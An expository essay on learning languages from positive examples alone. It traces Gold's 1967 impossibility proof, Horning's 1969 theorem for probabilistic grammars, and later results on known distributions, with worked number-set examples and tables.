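# Distributional assumptions that make positive-only data sufficient for learning

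## Gold's 1967 result: why correct examples alone can fail

Learning from positive data means inferring a rule from examples that obey it, without seeing any marked as breaking it. A child who hears only grammatical sentences faces a version of this task, as does a program that must infer from recordings of an expert driver which manoeuvres the expert would never make. If the learner's rule is too narrow, a correct example will eventually fall outside it, and the learner can then widen the rule. But if the rule is too broad, every correct example fits it, so the learner may never correct it.

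E. Mark Gold formalized this worry in *Language Identification in the Limit*, a 1964 RAND memorandum that he published as a journal article in 1967. He proved that for some very simple collections of candidate rules, no method of learning from correct examples alone always succeeds. His proof assumes almost nothing about where the examples come from, and later researchers made progress mainly by assuming more. In 1969 James Horning showed that certain grammars can be learned from correct examples drawn at random with suitable probabilities, and later theorems extended his result. More recently, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour, have also assumed that their data come from a distribution of a particular form. Whether they gain the same benefit depends on what the assumption does in the original theorems, and understanding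 that requires seeing why learning can fail without it.

### Languages, texts and guesses

In this literature, a language is any set of strings, and a grammar is a finite description of one. *Formal models of language learning* (Pinker, 1979) gives the standard description of a grammar as a list of rewriting rules that generates every sentence of the language and nothing else. Gold's argument also works for items other than sentences, as long as a learner can tell them apart. Whole numbers qualify, and they make the argument easier to follow. A positive example is an item that belongs to the language, and a negative example is an item labeled as not belonging to it.

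A finite set of positive examples cannot determine which language they came from. Pinker illustrates this with the single sentence "the dog barks". It could come from the language of all three-word strings, the language of all article-noun-verb sequences, English, or a language containing only that sentence. More sentences rule out some candidates but always leave infinitely many.

Gold therefore required less of the learner. It receives a text, which is an endless sequence of positive examples in which every member of the language appears at least once, in any order and with repeats allowed. After each example, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many examples, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner is not told when this has happened, and there is no limit on how many examples it may take.

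Gold's criterion is strict in one respect, because the learner must succeed on every text for every language in the class of candidates. Only a class of languages can be unlearnable in this sense, since a single language poses no problem. As Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, a learner who always guesses English, whatever it hears, identifies English perfectly.

### The finite sets and N

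Take as candidates the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set N of all positive integers.

Without N, the problem is easy because the learner can guess {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number seen so far. If the true language is {1, 2, 3} and the text begins 2, 1, 2, 3, the learner guesses {1, 2} three times and then {1, 2, 3}. The number 3 must eventually appear, and every guess after that is correct. But this learner fails on N, because its guess keeps growing and never becomes N.

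A learner who starts by guessing N has the opposite problem. If the true language is {1, 2, 3}, every example will be 1, 2 or 3, all of which belong to N. This error is called overgeneralization. The guess properly contains the true language, so no positive example can refute it.

A compromise is to guess N but switch to {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number seen so far, after 1,000 examples in a row with no larger number. This rule identifies every finite set {1, …, m}, but it fails on the text for N that consists of 1 repeated 1,001 times, then 2 repeated 1,001 times, then 3, and so on. The learner switches to a finite set during each block and returns to N at the start of the next, so its guesses never settle.

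Something similar happens to every learner. Imagine an adversary who knows how the learner works and chooses the examples one at a time.

1. The adversary presents 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}. If the learner never does, the endless run of 1s is a text for {1} on which it has failed, and the proof is over.
2. Once the learner has guessed {1}, the adversary presents 2 again and again until the learner guesses {1, 2}. If that guess never comes, the whole sequence is a text for {1, 2}, and the learner has failed on that.
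3. The adversary then moves to 3, to 4 and so on, each time waiting for the learner to name the finite set shown so far. Every number already presented also belongs to the next set, so the adversary never has to take anything back.
4. If some stage never ends, the learner has failed on a finite set. If every stage ends, all the positive integers have appeared and the sequence is a text for N. But along the way the learner has guessed {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and has never settled on N.

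So each learner fails on at least one text for at least one candidate, though which one depends on the learner. The proof assumes nothing about the learner's memory, speed or biases. Johnson stresses this in reply to several writers on language acquisition who had read the theorem as a result about an unbiased learner, or about one who tests every possible grammar. A preference for simple hypotheses does not help, and neither does treating the absence of an expected sentence as evidence against it, which is how the thousand-example rule above worked.

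The learner fails because of how the candidate languages nest, not because any one of them is complex. Sets like {1, 2, 3} and N are very simple, but any finite sample of N is contained in some finite candidate. Dana Angluin later turned this observation into an exact condition for learnability from text. By contrast, an infinite class in which no two languages share a member is trivial to learn, because the first example identifies the language.

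Gold's general theorem follows from the same argument. No learner can identify, from every text, a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. If the members of the infinite language are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, then the sets {a₁}, {a₁, a₂}, {a₁, a₂, a₃} and so on are all finite, so they are in the class, and the adversary can proceed as before. The theorem covers the regular languages, whose grammars are the simplest that allow unlimited repetition, and the context-free languages, whose grammars can also nest one phrase inside another, because both classes include every finite language and some infinite ones.

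### What a negative example adds

Suppose the source labels each item, so that the learner hears "2, yes" and "57, no", and every positive integer eventually comes up. Gold called such a source an informant. In the running example, the learner can now succeed by guessing N until the first "no" and then guessing {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number labeled "yes" so far. If the correct set is N, the learner never hears a "no" and keeps its first guess, which is correct. If the correct set is {1, 2, 3}, the learner eventually hears a "no" for some number above 3, which rules out N, and its guess is correct once 3 has also come up.

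A more general method, which Gold called identification by enumeration, shows why the labels matter. The learner puts all the candidate languages in a list and always guesses the first one consistent with the data so far. Every wrong language ahead of the true one differs from it on some item. An informant eventually presents that item with its label, and the learner rules out the wrong language for good. With a text, the learner can never rule out a wrong language that contains the true one. In the running example, N must be somewhere in the list, say in hundredth place. At most 99 of the finite sets can come before it, and on a text for any other finite set the learner never gets past N.

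### An adversary who controls the order

The adversary in the proof is a way of picking one bad text out of all the possible ones, and one is enough because the learner must succeed on every text. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) presents Gold's model the same way, with an adversary who lists the strings of the language one by one. The adversary must be able to repeat old items until the learner guesses wrong and only then release the next item, so the order of the examples depends on the learner's mistakes.

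Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, objects that Gold required success on every presentation, however "bizarre or misleading", even though a text is an infinite sequence that need contain each string only once. Johnson objects similarly on psychological grounds that children have to learn in normal surroundings, and that the theorem does not show that the texts that cause failure ever occur there. The theorem is correct, but how it applies to an actual learner depends on the source of that learner's examples.

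Gold had already found that what can be learned depends on how the text is produced. Besides arbitrary texts, he considered texts produced by a computer program, and the negative theorem still holds for these. He then restricted the programs to primitive recursive ones, roughly those in which every loop has a limit fixed before the loop begins, so that they are certain to halt. With such texts, a learner that may answer with a generator, meaning a program that lists the members of the language, can identify every language that any program can list.

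The learner again succeeds by enumeration. All primitive recursive programs can be listed, and the learner guesses the first one whose output matches the examples so far, item by item and in order. A wrong program's output differs from the text at some position, and the learner discards the program there. Eventually the learner reaches a program that produces exactly this text, and that program is a generator for the language.

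In the running example, this learner would guess something like "the program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on", never N alone. If the fourth example is a 1, that guess is refuted, even though 1 belongs to N. A positive example can refute this overgeneral guess because the guess also specifies how the examples are generated.

Johnson calls this result an anomaly. It fails if the learner must answer with a tester, a program that decides whether any given item belongs to the language. Even a learner that has found the right program and seen it print 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 has no general way to work out whether it will ever print a 4. Gold's results for the different sources, as Johnson restates them, compare as follows.

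| What the learner receives | Form of the answer | Largest of Gold's standard classes that is identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | Tester or generator | The finite languages |
| Text from any computable procedure | Tester or generator | The finite languages |
| Text from a primitive recursive procedure | Tester | The finite languages |
| Text from a primitive recursive procedure | Generator | All languages that a program can list |
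| Positive and negative examples | Tester or generator | Languages whose membership a primitive recursive procedure can decide |

With the right restriction on the source (fourth row), a learner can identify a larger class from positive examples alone than it can from labelled examples (fifth row). The restriction is hard to defend as a model of anything in nature, since few sources of examples follow a fixed program that a learner could hope to match item for item.

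### Random sources

A more natural restriction is that the examples come at random. A probability distribution over a set of items assigns each item a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. For {1, 2, 3, 4}, we might assign 1/4 to each number. Equal probabilities are impossible on N, but we can assign 1/2 to the number 1, 1/4 to 2, 1/8 to 3 and so on. The support of a distribution is the set of items with probability above zero. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) follows Angluin in calling a distribution valid when its support equals one of the candidate languages. Examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn separately from the same distribution, like repeated throws of one die.

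When examples are drawn at random, an adversary no longer chooses their order. If an item has probability p, the chance that it is missing from the first m draws is (1 − p)^m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. For example, if 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, the chance of not seeing 4 is about 5.6 percent in ten draws and about 0.3 percent in twenty. As Clark explains, i.i.d. draws from a distribution whose support is the language therefore form a text with probability one. Misleading sequences remain possible, so the standard of success changes slightly to identification with probability one, which allows the learner to fail on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero.

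Probabilities also let the learner compare hypotheses that all fit the data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data, which for i.i.d. examples is the product of the probabilities of the separate draws. Suppose ten draws are 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. The sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and N contain all ten, so in Gold's setting the data rule out none of them. If each finite set gives its members equal probability and N has the halving probabilities above, the likelihood of {1, 2, 3} is (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. For {1, 2, 3, 4} it is (1/4)^10, about 18 times lower, and for N it is (1/2)^21, about 36 times lower. The two larger sets have lower likelihoods because they give some of their probability to numbers that did not appear.

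How much the missing numbers count against N depends on the distribution assumed for it. Suppose that distribution gives 0.33 to each of 1, 2 and 3 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over all the larger numbers. Its support is still N, but the likelihood of the same ten draws is now only about a tenth lower than under {1, 2, 3}. A learner who does not know which distribution N comes with therefore cannot tell how much the missing numbers should count. Which assumptions about the source make positive examples sufficient?

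## Horning's 1969 theorem for probabilistic grammars

Horning's Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), gave the first answer. He assumed that each candidate grammar has its own probabilities, which the learner knows, and that the examples are drawn at random from one of the candidates. Horning proved that, under these assumptions, a learner who sees only correct strings can make the probability of a wrong guess arbitrarily small, given enough strings.

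### The assumptions

Horning worked with probabilistic grammars, in which every rule has a probability. One of his examples generates arithmetic expressions. A sum is a term with probability 2/3, or a shorter sum plus a term with probability 1/3. A term is a factor or a shorter term times a factor, with probability 1/2 each. A factor is the letter a with probability 3/4, or a sum in brackets with probability 1/4. The probability of an expression is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to produce it, which for a+a is 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 1/32. The grammar therefore defines a distribution over strings as well as a language.

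The main theorem rests on three assumptions.

1. The candidates form a countable list of probabilistic grammars with known rule probabilities, so the learner can compute the probability of any string under any candidate.
2. Each candidate has a prior probability above zero, meaning a probability of being the true grammar before any data arrive. The learner can compute these priors and, for any threshold, can compute a point in the list after which every prior is below it.
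3. The examples are i.i.d. draws from one of the grammars on the list.

A candidate's assigned distribution is the one that a theorem attaches to it in this way and lets the learner compute or bound. Gold's learner had no such distribution. Horning called the i.i.d. condition "the really strong condition". He thought it almost certainly held for photographs of particle tracks, which physicists were then describing with grammars. He thought it was perhaps roughly true of speech and plainly false for some other uses.

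If two or more grammars on the list define the same distribution, no sample can distinguish them. Horning therefore required the learner to find the one with the highest prior probability, which he called the best grammar.

### Simplicity against fit

Without probabilities, always guessing the simplest grammar that generates the whole sample fails, as enumeration did in Gold's setting, because no positive example can rule out a simple grammar whose language is too large.

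Horning's score for a grammar is its prior multiplied by its likelihood. If the prior is lower for longer grammars, this score penalizes two bad guesses that are always available. The universal grammar, which generates every string over the alphabet, is very simple but has a low likelihood because it spreads its probability over so many strings that never turn up. A grammar that merely lists the sample fits the data as closely as possible, but it has a low prior because it is long, and it cannot generate any new string.

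The trade-off is easier to see in bits. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so an event of probability 1/8 takes three, and the grammar with the highest score is the one that needs the fewest bits in total. To assign probabilities to the grammars themselves, Horning used what he called a grammar-grammar, a probabilistic grammar whose strings are written grammars. In his example, each two-way choice made in writing a grammar adds one bit.

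Horning's sample consists of ten strings: b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa and aabb. Each has an even number of a's, and together they contain 32 letters. The universal grammar has one rule, S → a | b | aS | bS, where the bars separate alternatives. Horning's adviser Jerome Feldman had inferred a grammar with two rules, S → b | bS | aA and A → a | bA | aS, which generates exactly the nonempty strings with an even number of a's. The symbol A indicates an unpaired a.

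Horning gave the alternatives in each rule equal probability. Each derivation step adds one letter, so each letter takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits under the universal grammar and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits under Feldman's.

| | Cost of the grammar | Cost of the sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal grammar | 15 bits | 32 × 2 = 64 bits | 79 bits |
| Feldman's grammar | 23 bits | 32 × 1.58 = 50.56 bits | 73.56 bits |

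Horning calculated that the difference of 5.44 bits makes Feldman's grammar about 44 times as probable as the universal one. Without rounding log₂ 3, the ratio is 39. The 15 and 23 bits also leave out one bit per rule for the symbol on its left, and including it would lower the ratio to 19, so Feldman's grammar would still be more probable.

Feldman's grammar is preferred because the sample is long enough. It is assigned 8 more bits than the universal grammar but saves about 0.415 bits per letter, so it makes up the difference after 20 letters. A few months earlier, *Grammatical Complexity and Inference* (Feldman, Gips and colleagues, 1969) had assigned the same two grammars 28 and 12 bits, and on those figures the larger grammar is preferred from 39 letters. The number of bits assigned to each grammar affects how long the learner goes on preferring the universal grammar, but the saving per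 letter is the same under both schemes, and the total saving eventually exceeds any fixed difference between the grammars.

Horning's small grammar-grammar cannot generate a grammar that lists the ten strings, but we can roughly estimate the length of one. Suppose the encoding uses one bit for each letter, one bit after each letter to mark whether the string continues, and one bit after each string to mark whether another follows. The list then takes 32 + 32 + 10 = 74 bits. Choosing among ten equally likely strings adds 3.3 bits per example, for a total of about 107 bits. Each new string adds more than 2 bits per letter to the list, while Feldman's grammar generates it with 1.58 bits per letter, so the list's disadvantage grows with every new string.

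### The procedure EB

A learner cannot compute scores for infinitely many grammars. After each example, Horning's enumerative Bayesian procedure (EB) finds the highest score in the whole list by examining only part of it.

1. Go down the list to the first grammar that generates every string in the sample.
2. Compute that grammar's score, δ.
3. Find a point in the list after which every prior is below δ.
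4. Compute the scores of the grammars up to that point, and guess the one with the highest (the earliest, if there is a tie).

The search can stop there because a grammar whose prior is below δ cannot score higher than the one found in step 1, however well it fits the data. A likelihood is at most one, so a grammar's score is at most its prior.

Horning notes that the procedure does not rely on any special property of grammars, so we can try it on the number sets from the previous section. N has a prior of 1/2, {1} has 1/4, {1, 2} has 1/8, and so on, halving each time. We use the same distributions as before (equal probabilities within each finite set, halving probabilities for N) and the same ten draws: 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3.

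N is the first candidate that contains all the examples, and its score is 1/2 × (1/2)^21, or about 1 in 4.2 million. The prior of {1, …, m} falls below that once m reaches 22, so the learner need only check N and the first 21 finite sets. The set {1, 2, 3} has the highest score of these, 1/16 × (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 945,000, so the learner guesses it, even though N has eight times its prior and is consistent with every example.

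Horning also found a way to stop sooner. A sample's likelihood is highest under a distribution whose probabilities equal the observed frequencies, here 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. That maximum is about 0.000019, and dividing δ by it raises the threshold enough that the learner needs to check only N and the first five finite sets.

### Why the wrong grammars lose

EB always finds the highest-scoring grammar, but that grammar might be the wrong one. Horning's Theorem V.7 limits how often this happens. Let B be the best grammar, and let a rival be any grammar with a different distribution. By the theorem, for any factor c, such as 2, and any small probability ε, there is a sample size beyond which B's score is at least c times that of every rival, except on samples whose total probability is below ε.

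Take one rival G and a sample S of k strings drawn from B. Define

r(S) = c × P(G) P(S | G) / (P(B) P(S | B)),

where P(G) and P(B) are the priors and P(S | G) and P(S | B) the likelihoods. The sample is bad for B, as against this rival, when r(S) is above 1. On every bad sample r(S) and its square root both exceed 1, and they are never negative. The probability of a bad sample is therefore no greater than the average of r(S), and no greater than the average of √r(S). Horning used the plain average for the improbable rivals and the average of the square root for the others.

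**Improbable rivals.** Averaging r(S) over samples from B weights each sample by P(S | B). This cancels the same term in the denominator and leaves c P(G)/P(B) times a sum of probabilities under G, which is at most one. So the chance that G causes trouble is at most c P(G)/P(B). This bound is proportional to G's prior and does not improve with more data. The priors sum to at most one, so beyond some point in the list the remaining ones sum to less than ε P(B)/(2c). The rivals beyond that point therefore have a combined chance of causing trouble below ε/2, whatever the sample size.

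**The remaining rivals.** Only finitely many are left; say there are M. For each of them the average of √r(S) is

√(c P(G)/P(B)) × R^k, where R is the sum over all strings x of √(P(x | B) P(x | G)).

R equals one if the two distributions are identical. Otherwise it is less than one, so R^k shrinks towards zero as k grows. With enough examples, each of the M bounds falls below ε/(2M), so their sum is less than ε/2. Adding the other ε/2 gives a total bound of ε.

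R measures how quickly data separate a rival from the truth. If the truth is {1, 2, 3}, R is 0.87 for {1, 2, 3, 4} and 0.90 for N with the halving probabilities. After a hundred examples, 0.87^k is below one in a million. For the version of N that gives the numbers above 3 a total probability of only 0.01, R is 0.995. R^k is then still 0.6 after a hundred examples and takes about a thousand to fall below 0.01.

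The argument holds whether or not one language contains another. N contains {1, 2, 3}, but its assigned distribution is different, so R is below one and the learner rejects N. Assuming known probabilities avoids overgeneralization because the learner compares distributions, and two grammars for different languages have different supports and therefore different distributions. The prior is needed because an infinite list may contain rivals whose distributions come arbitrarily close to the true one, with values of R arbitrarily close to one, so no single sample size is enough to rule out all of them.

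### What the theorem concludes

Corollary V.9 applies the theorem to the procedure. The probability that EB guesses anything other than the best grammar tends to zero as the sample grows.

That is weaker than identification with probability one. Suppose a learner guesses wrongly at the k-th example with probability 1/k, independently each time. Its chance of error tends to zero, but its chance of making no mistakes on examples 1,001 to 2,000 is exactly one half. The same is true of examples 2,001 to 4,000, 4,001 to 8,000, and so on, so with probability one it never stops making mistakes. Horning's corollary does not rule out this pattern, though later theorems on lists of languages with known probabilities do.

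The prior can be almost anything. Horning observes that a learner with no information about which grammars are likely could give the i-th grammar a prior of 1/2^i and still converge, since a bad choice of prior only delays learning. The priors need to be correct only for his further claim that EB is right at each sample size as often as any procedure could be. The learner still needs some prior, because without one it could not determine when to stop searching the list. However, the proof assumes that the samples are drawn from one of the assigned distributions, so it gives no guarantee if the real source has a distribution that is not on the list.

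### Relaxing the assumptions

Horning's Chapter VII drops the strong assumption that the learner knows the rule probabilities. The learner cannot simply treat all alternatives in a rule as equally likely, because the average expression in the arithmetic grammar above would then be infinitely long. Instead, the learner starts with a prior distribution over the possible probabilities and updates it by counting how often the sample uses each alternative. The prior soon matters little. If the sample uses one alternative 600 times out of 1,000, a learner with no initial opinion estimates its probability at 0.5998, and a learner who was initially fairly confident that it was 0.5 estimates 0.591.

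To score a grammar, the learner then averages the likelihood over all possible values of the probabilities. Horning states that EB still converges to a grammar that can reproduce the true distribution and, among such grammars, to one with the fewest adjustable probabilities. This preference surprised him. He only sketches the derivation, so the result is less well supported than Theorem V.7.

The absence of a string is also much weaker evidence in this version. Suppose the source produces only the string a, and compare the rule S → a with the broader rule S → a | b. If the learner knows that the broader rule gives each string probability 1/2, then 1,000 a's have likelihood (1/2)^1000 under it. If the probability is unknown and all values are initially equally credible, Horning's formula gives 1/1,001. The evidence still favors S → a, but by a factor of about 1,000 instead of 2^1000, because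 the learner must allow for the possibility that b is just rare.

Chapter X allows for errors in the sample, assuming that each string has a fixed probability of being noise and that the learner knows both this probability and the distribution of the noise. Each grammar's distribution then becomes a mixture of its own strings and noise strings. Grammars that had different distributions still do, unless everything is noise, so the proof still holds. Horning also sketches how to estimate the error rate from the data, but the learner must still know the noise distribution. Errors still make learning harder in practice, since the learner can no longer discard a grammar for failing to generate a string in the sample.

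Horning considers independence the least important assumption. He asserts that a nearly identical proof works for dependent strings as long as each string's relative frequency converges to its probability, but he does not write the proof out. This would not cover a deliberately chosen sample, because a person picking examples tends to give each string only once, starting with the likely ones, so the sample lacks the frequencies that EB depends on. Horning conjectures that a modified procedure would handle such samples.

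### What the programs could learn

Horning showed that probabilistic context-free grammars can be learned from positive examples alone, given his assumptions, but not that they can be learned efficiently. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* says only that he showed learning such grammars to be possible. A recent blog post, *How J.J. Horning Unlocked the Logic of Language* (2026), says he proved that the probabilities in a context-free grammar "can be learned efficiently from positive examples alone". The post also conflates finding the rules with estimating their probabilities, two tasks that *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (2020) separates. Horning's main theorem is about finding the rules when the probabilities are already known.

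The trouble is the length of the list. Count the grammars over a two-letter alphabet by the number of symbols that their rules can rewrite, such as S and A above. In finite-state grammars, like Feldman's, each alternative is a letter with at most one such symbol after it. In Chomsky normal form, which is enough for every context-free language that leaves out the empty string, each alternative is a single letter or a pair of symbols. Horning's formulas give these totals:

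| Symbols to rewrite | Finite-state grammars | Grammars in normal form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 17 million | 8.6 billion |
| 4 | 1.1 trillion | 4.7 × 10^21 |

Horning wrote his programs in LISP and ran them on Stanford's IBM 360/67. An early version checked 440 of the 4,096 two-symbol finite-state grammars in two minutes. It rejected 363 of them because they contained useless rules or could not generate the single string b, and none of the other 77 could have generated both b and bb. Computing the scores took a few seconds at most, and the program spent nearly all its time listing grammars that the sample ruled out at once.

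Horning then found a way to avoid listing many of the grammars. If a grammar cannot generate the sample, neither can any grammar made by splitting one of its symbols into two, so the program can skip every grammar derived from it this way. The final program used this method and also estimated rule probabilities. On strings of a's of odd length, it began with the universal grammar and switched to a correct two-rule grammar at the seventh string, in a run of about three minutes. On strings of a's of length 1, 4, 7 and so on, which need three rules, it ran for 45 minutes. It listed the right grammar, but that grammar still scored 3.7 bits worse than the universal one. About two more strings would have put the right grammar ahead, but the next string set off another round of splitting that took up the rest of the run.

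Horning called the programs disappointing in their efficiency and too slow for all but very small grammars. A faster computer would fix the slowness that came from the machine and from LISP, but the growth in the table would remain. He doubted that better pruning would ever make it practical to find the grammar of the programming language ALGOL 60, since it has scores of symbols and far too many simpler grammars come before it. He also thought the sample needed to favour it would be "staggering". Faster methods would have to avoid going through the list at all. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) still describes progress as limited when the learner sees only strings and not their grammatical structure.

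## 1986 to 1992: any list of languages with known probabilities

Horning's learner weighs each grammar by its prior and its likelihood. In their 1986 textbook *Systems That Learn*, Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein showed that a learner doesn't need priors, likelihoods or grammars. Their theorem applies to any list of languages that a computer can work with, provided each language has its own known probabilities. Their learner only checks which strings have appeared so far. With probability one it eventually stops making mistakes, which Horning's corollary did not guarantee.

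The proof below follows Clark, who thought few people knew it. Writers usually credit Horning with showing that probabilistic context-free grammars can be learned, but Clark thought this understates how general the result is.

### The theorem

The theorem has three conditions.

1. The candidates form a list, and one program can decide whether any given string belongs to any given language on it.
2. Each language has an assigned distribution whose support is exactly that language, and one program can compute the probability of any string under any of these distributions.
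3. The examples are i.i.d. draws from the distribution assigned to one of the languages.

Under these conditions, a single learner identifies every language on the list with probability one.

Distributions with the right support are easy to construct. Equal probabilities work for a finite language. For any nonempty set of whole numbers, Fontani's *Efficient Measure Learning* gives each number with k binary digits the weight 1/2^(2k+1), then divides by the total weight of the set. On N, this gives 1/2 to the number 1, 1/8 each to 2 and 3, 1/32 each to 4, 5, 6 and 7, and so on. On {1, 2, 3}, it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The third condition is much harder to meet, because the examples must come from the distribution that the learner assumes.

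### The proof

All strings are listed in a fixed order, shortest first. A sample agrees with a language through n if both contain the same strings among the first n. For example, the sample 2, 1, 3, 1 agrees with N through 3, but not through 4, because 4 is missing. It agrees with {1, 2, 3} through every n.

Suppose the true language is L. Strings outside L have probability zero, so we can ignore the possibility that one appears. The sample can then fail to agree with L through n only if some member of L among the first n strings has not appeared yet. Let p be the lowest probability of any of these members. Each of them is missing from m independent draws with probability at most (1 − p)^m, and there are at most n of them, so the chance that at least one is missing is at most

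n(1 − p)^m.

For a fixed n, the chance of disagreement shrinks to zero as m grows. The learner can therefore compute, for each language, a number of draws after which this chance is below 2^(−n). Let d(n) be the largest of these numbers for the first n languages on the list. If the true language is among those n, then after d(n) draws the sample agrees with it through n with probability above 1 − 2^(−n). No such number exists for arbitrary texts, because they can repeat one item any number of times before presenting another.

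The learner works as follows.

1. After m draws, find the largest n, up to m itself, for which d(n) is at most m.
2. Among the first n languages on the list, guess the first one that agrees with the sample through n.
3. If there is no such language, repeat the previous guess.

The proof uses the Borel-Cantelli lemma to show that L passes this test at every stage from some point on. By this lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. For infinitely many to happen, at least one must happen after any given point in the sequence. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities after that point, which becomes arbitrarily small as the point moves later.

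Here the n-th event is that the first d(n) draws fail to agree with L through n. If L is fifth on the list, the probability of this event is at most 2^(−n) from stage 5 onwards, and these bounds add up to 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + ... = 1/16. The probabilities for the four earlier stages add at most 4, so the total is finite and, with probability one, L fails the test at only finitely many stages. Draws after the first d(n) cannot undo the agreement, since they only add members of L.

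The learner must also reject the languages ahead of L on the list. Each differs from L on at least one string. Once n is large enough to include these strings, a sample that agrees with L through n cannot agree with any earlier language. From then on, the learner guesses L.

The limit has to shrink quickly with n for this to work. Clark illustrates this with a series of unfair coins. If the n-th coin lands heads with probability 2^(−n), only finitely many coins land heads. If the probability is 1/n, the probabilities sum to infinity and infinitely many do. The learner in the previous section, who errs on the k-th example with probability 1/k, likewise makes infinitely many mistakes.

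### Waiting times for the finite sets and N

The list starts with N, followed by {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. As before, each x in N has probability 2^(−x), and the members of each finite set have equal probabilities.

This example uses the first three numbers and a permitted error of 1/8. Under N, the rarest of them is 3, with probability 1/8. The bound 3(7/8)^m is about 0.139 after 23 draws and 0.122 after 24, so 24 draws suffice. Under {1, 2, 3}, each number has probability 1/3, and the bound 3(2/3)^m is below 1/8 after 8 draws.

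The bound for N is larger than necessary because it is calculated as if 1 and 2 were as rare as 3. The chance of missing at least one of the three falls below 1/8 after 17 draws. Using the bound delays the learner but does not affect the proof.

At every stage from the second on, N needs the longest wait of the languages considered, because its members become rarer and rarer.

| Stage n | Numbers checked | Permitted chance of a gap | Waiting time d(n) from the bound |
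|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 draws |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 8 draws |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1/8 | 24 draws |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 1/16 | 65 draws |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 1/32 | 160 draws |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 1/1,024 | 9,452 draws |

Suppose the true language is {1, 2, 3}. By the 24th draw, the learner has almost certainly seen all three numbers, but it still guesses N, which is first on the list and agrees with the sample on the numbers up to 3. At the 65th draw, it starts checking for 4. N now fails because 4 has not appeared, and {1} and {1, 2} fail because they lack 3. The learner therefore guesses {1, 2, 3} and keeps that guess from then on. It would guess wrong at this draw only if 1, 2 or 3 were still missing, which has a probability of about one in 93 billion.

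If N is the true language, there is a 1.5 percent chance that one of the first four numbers has not appeared in the first 65 draws. The missing number is usually 4, and the learner then wrongly guesses {1, 2, 3} at least until 4 appears. Such errors become rarer, and the chance of making any from stage 10 onwards is below 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 and so on, which adds up to 1/512.

This learner resembles the one in Gold's setting that abandoned N after 1,000 examples without seeing a larger number, but its waiting time keeps growing, fast enough for the probabilities assigned to N. Gold's adversary could still choose a sequence that defeats it, but random draws produce such a sequence with probability zero.

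### When a missing string counts as evidence

A learner that treats missing strings as evidence has to distinguish strings that are missing because they are not in the language from strings it just hasn't seen. Vitányi and Chater (2017) point out in *Identification of Probabilities* that if a category has infinitely many possible instances, the learner will never have seen most of them.

After the waiting time of d(n) draws, the learner counts the absence of any of the first n strings against a language that contains it, but does not yet count the absence of later strings. In 65 draws from N, the number 4 has a 1.5 percent chance of not appearing, while 40 is almost certain to be missing. The learner therefore treats the absence of 4 as a reason to reject N and ignores the absence of 40. It will sometimes reject the true language because a member is late to appear, but with probability one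 this happens only finitely many times.

Clark uses an example to answer the claim that only negative examples can correct an overgeneral guess. The true language consists of aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on, and the learner starts with the language of all strings of a's. Suppose the larger language gives probability 1/2 to a, 1/4 to aa, 1/8 to aaa and so on, and the smaller one gives 1/2 to aa, 1/4 to aaaa and so on. If these are the first two languages on the list, the learner almost certainly switches to the smaller one at the eighth draw. If the larger language were the true one, the chance of eight draws without the string a would be 1 in 256.

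### Approximate probabilities

In 1988 Dana Angluin extended the theorem to probabilities that a program can only approximate. A distribution is approximately computable if a program can find the probability of any string to within any positive margin of error (Heinz 2012, *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*). Angluin assumed a list of distributions and a single program that approximates all of them this way. Given i.i.d. draws from one of the distributions, her learner identifies that distribution in the limit with probability one. This also identifies the language, which is the distribution's support.

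An approximate probability may not show whether a string belongs to the language. If the program returns 0.0004 with a margin of 0.001, the string might be rare or it might have probability zero. Shrinking the margin would eventually show that a rare string has a probability above zero, but no margin above zero can show that a probability is exactly zero. The test in the earlier proof depends on which strings belong to each language, so the learner might be unable to carry it out.

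Angluin's learner uses frequencies instead. According to Vitányi and Chater, her proof relies on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the law of the iterated logarithm. For whole numbers, the test finds the largest difference, over all x, between the observed share of draws up to x and the probability that a distribution gives to the numbers up to x. If the distribution is the true one, the law implies that with probability one this difference eventually stays below a tolerance of √(2 ln ln m / m), where m is the number of draws. If the distribution is wrong, the difference approaches a value above zero, so it eventually exceeds the shrinking tolerance. A learner can therefore succeed by guessing the first distribution on the list whose difference is within the tolerance.

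For example, suppose the draws come from {1, 2, 3} with equal probabilities. If N has its halving probabilities, the largest difference settles at 1/6, because N gives the number 1 a probability of 1/2 and only a third of the draws are 1s. The tolerance falls below 1/6 after about 110 draws. If N instead gives 0.33 to each of 1, 2 and 3 and 0.01 in total to everything above, the largest difference settles at 0.01, and the tolerance takes about 47,500 draws to fall below that.

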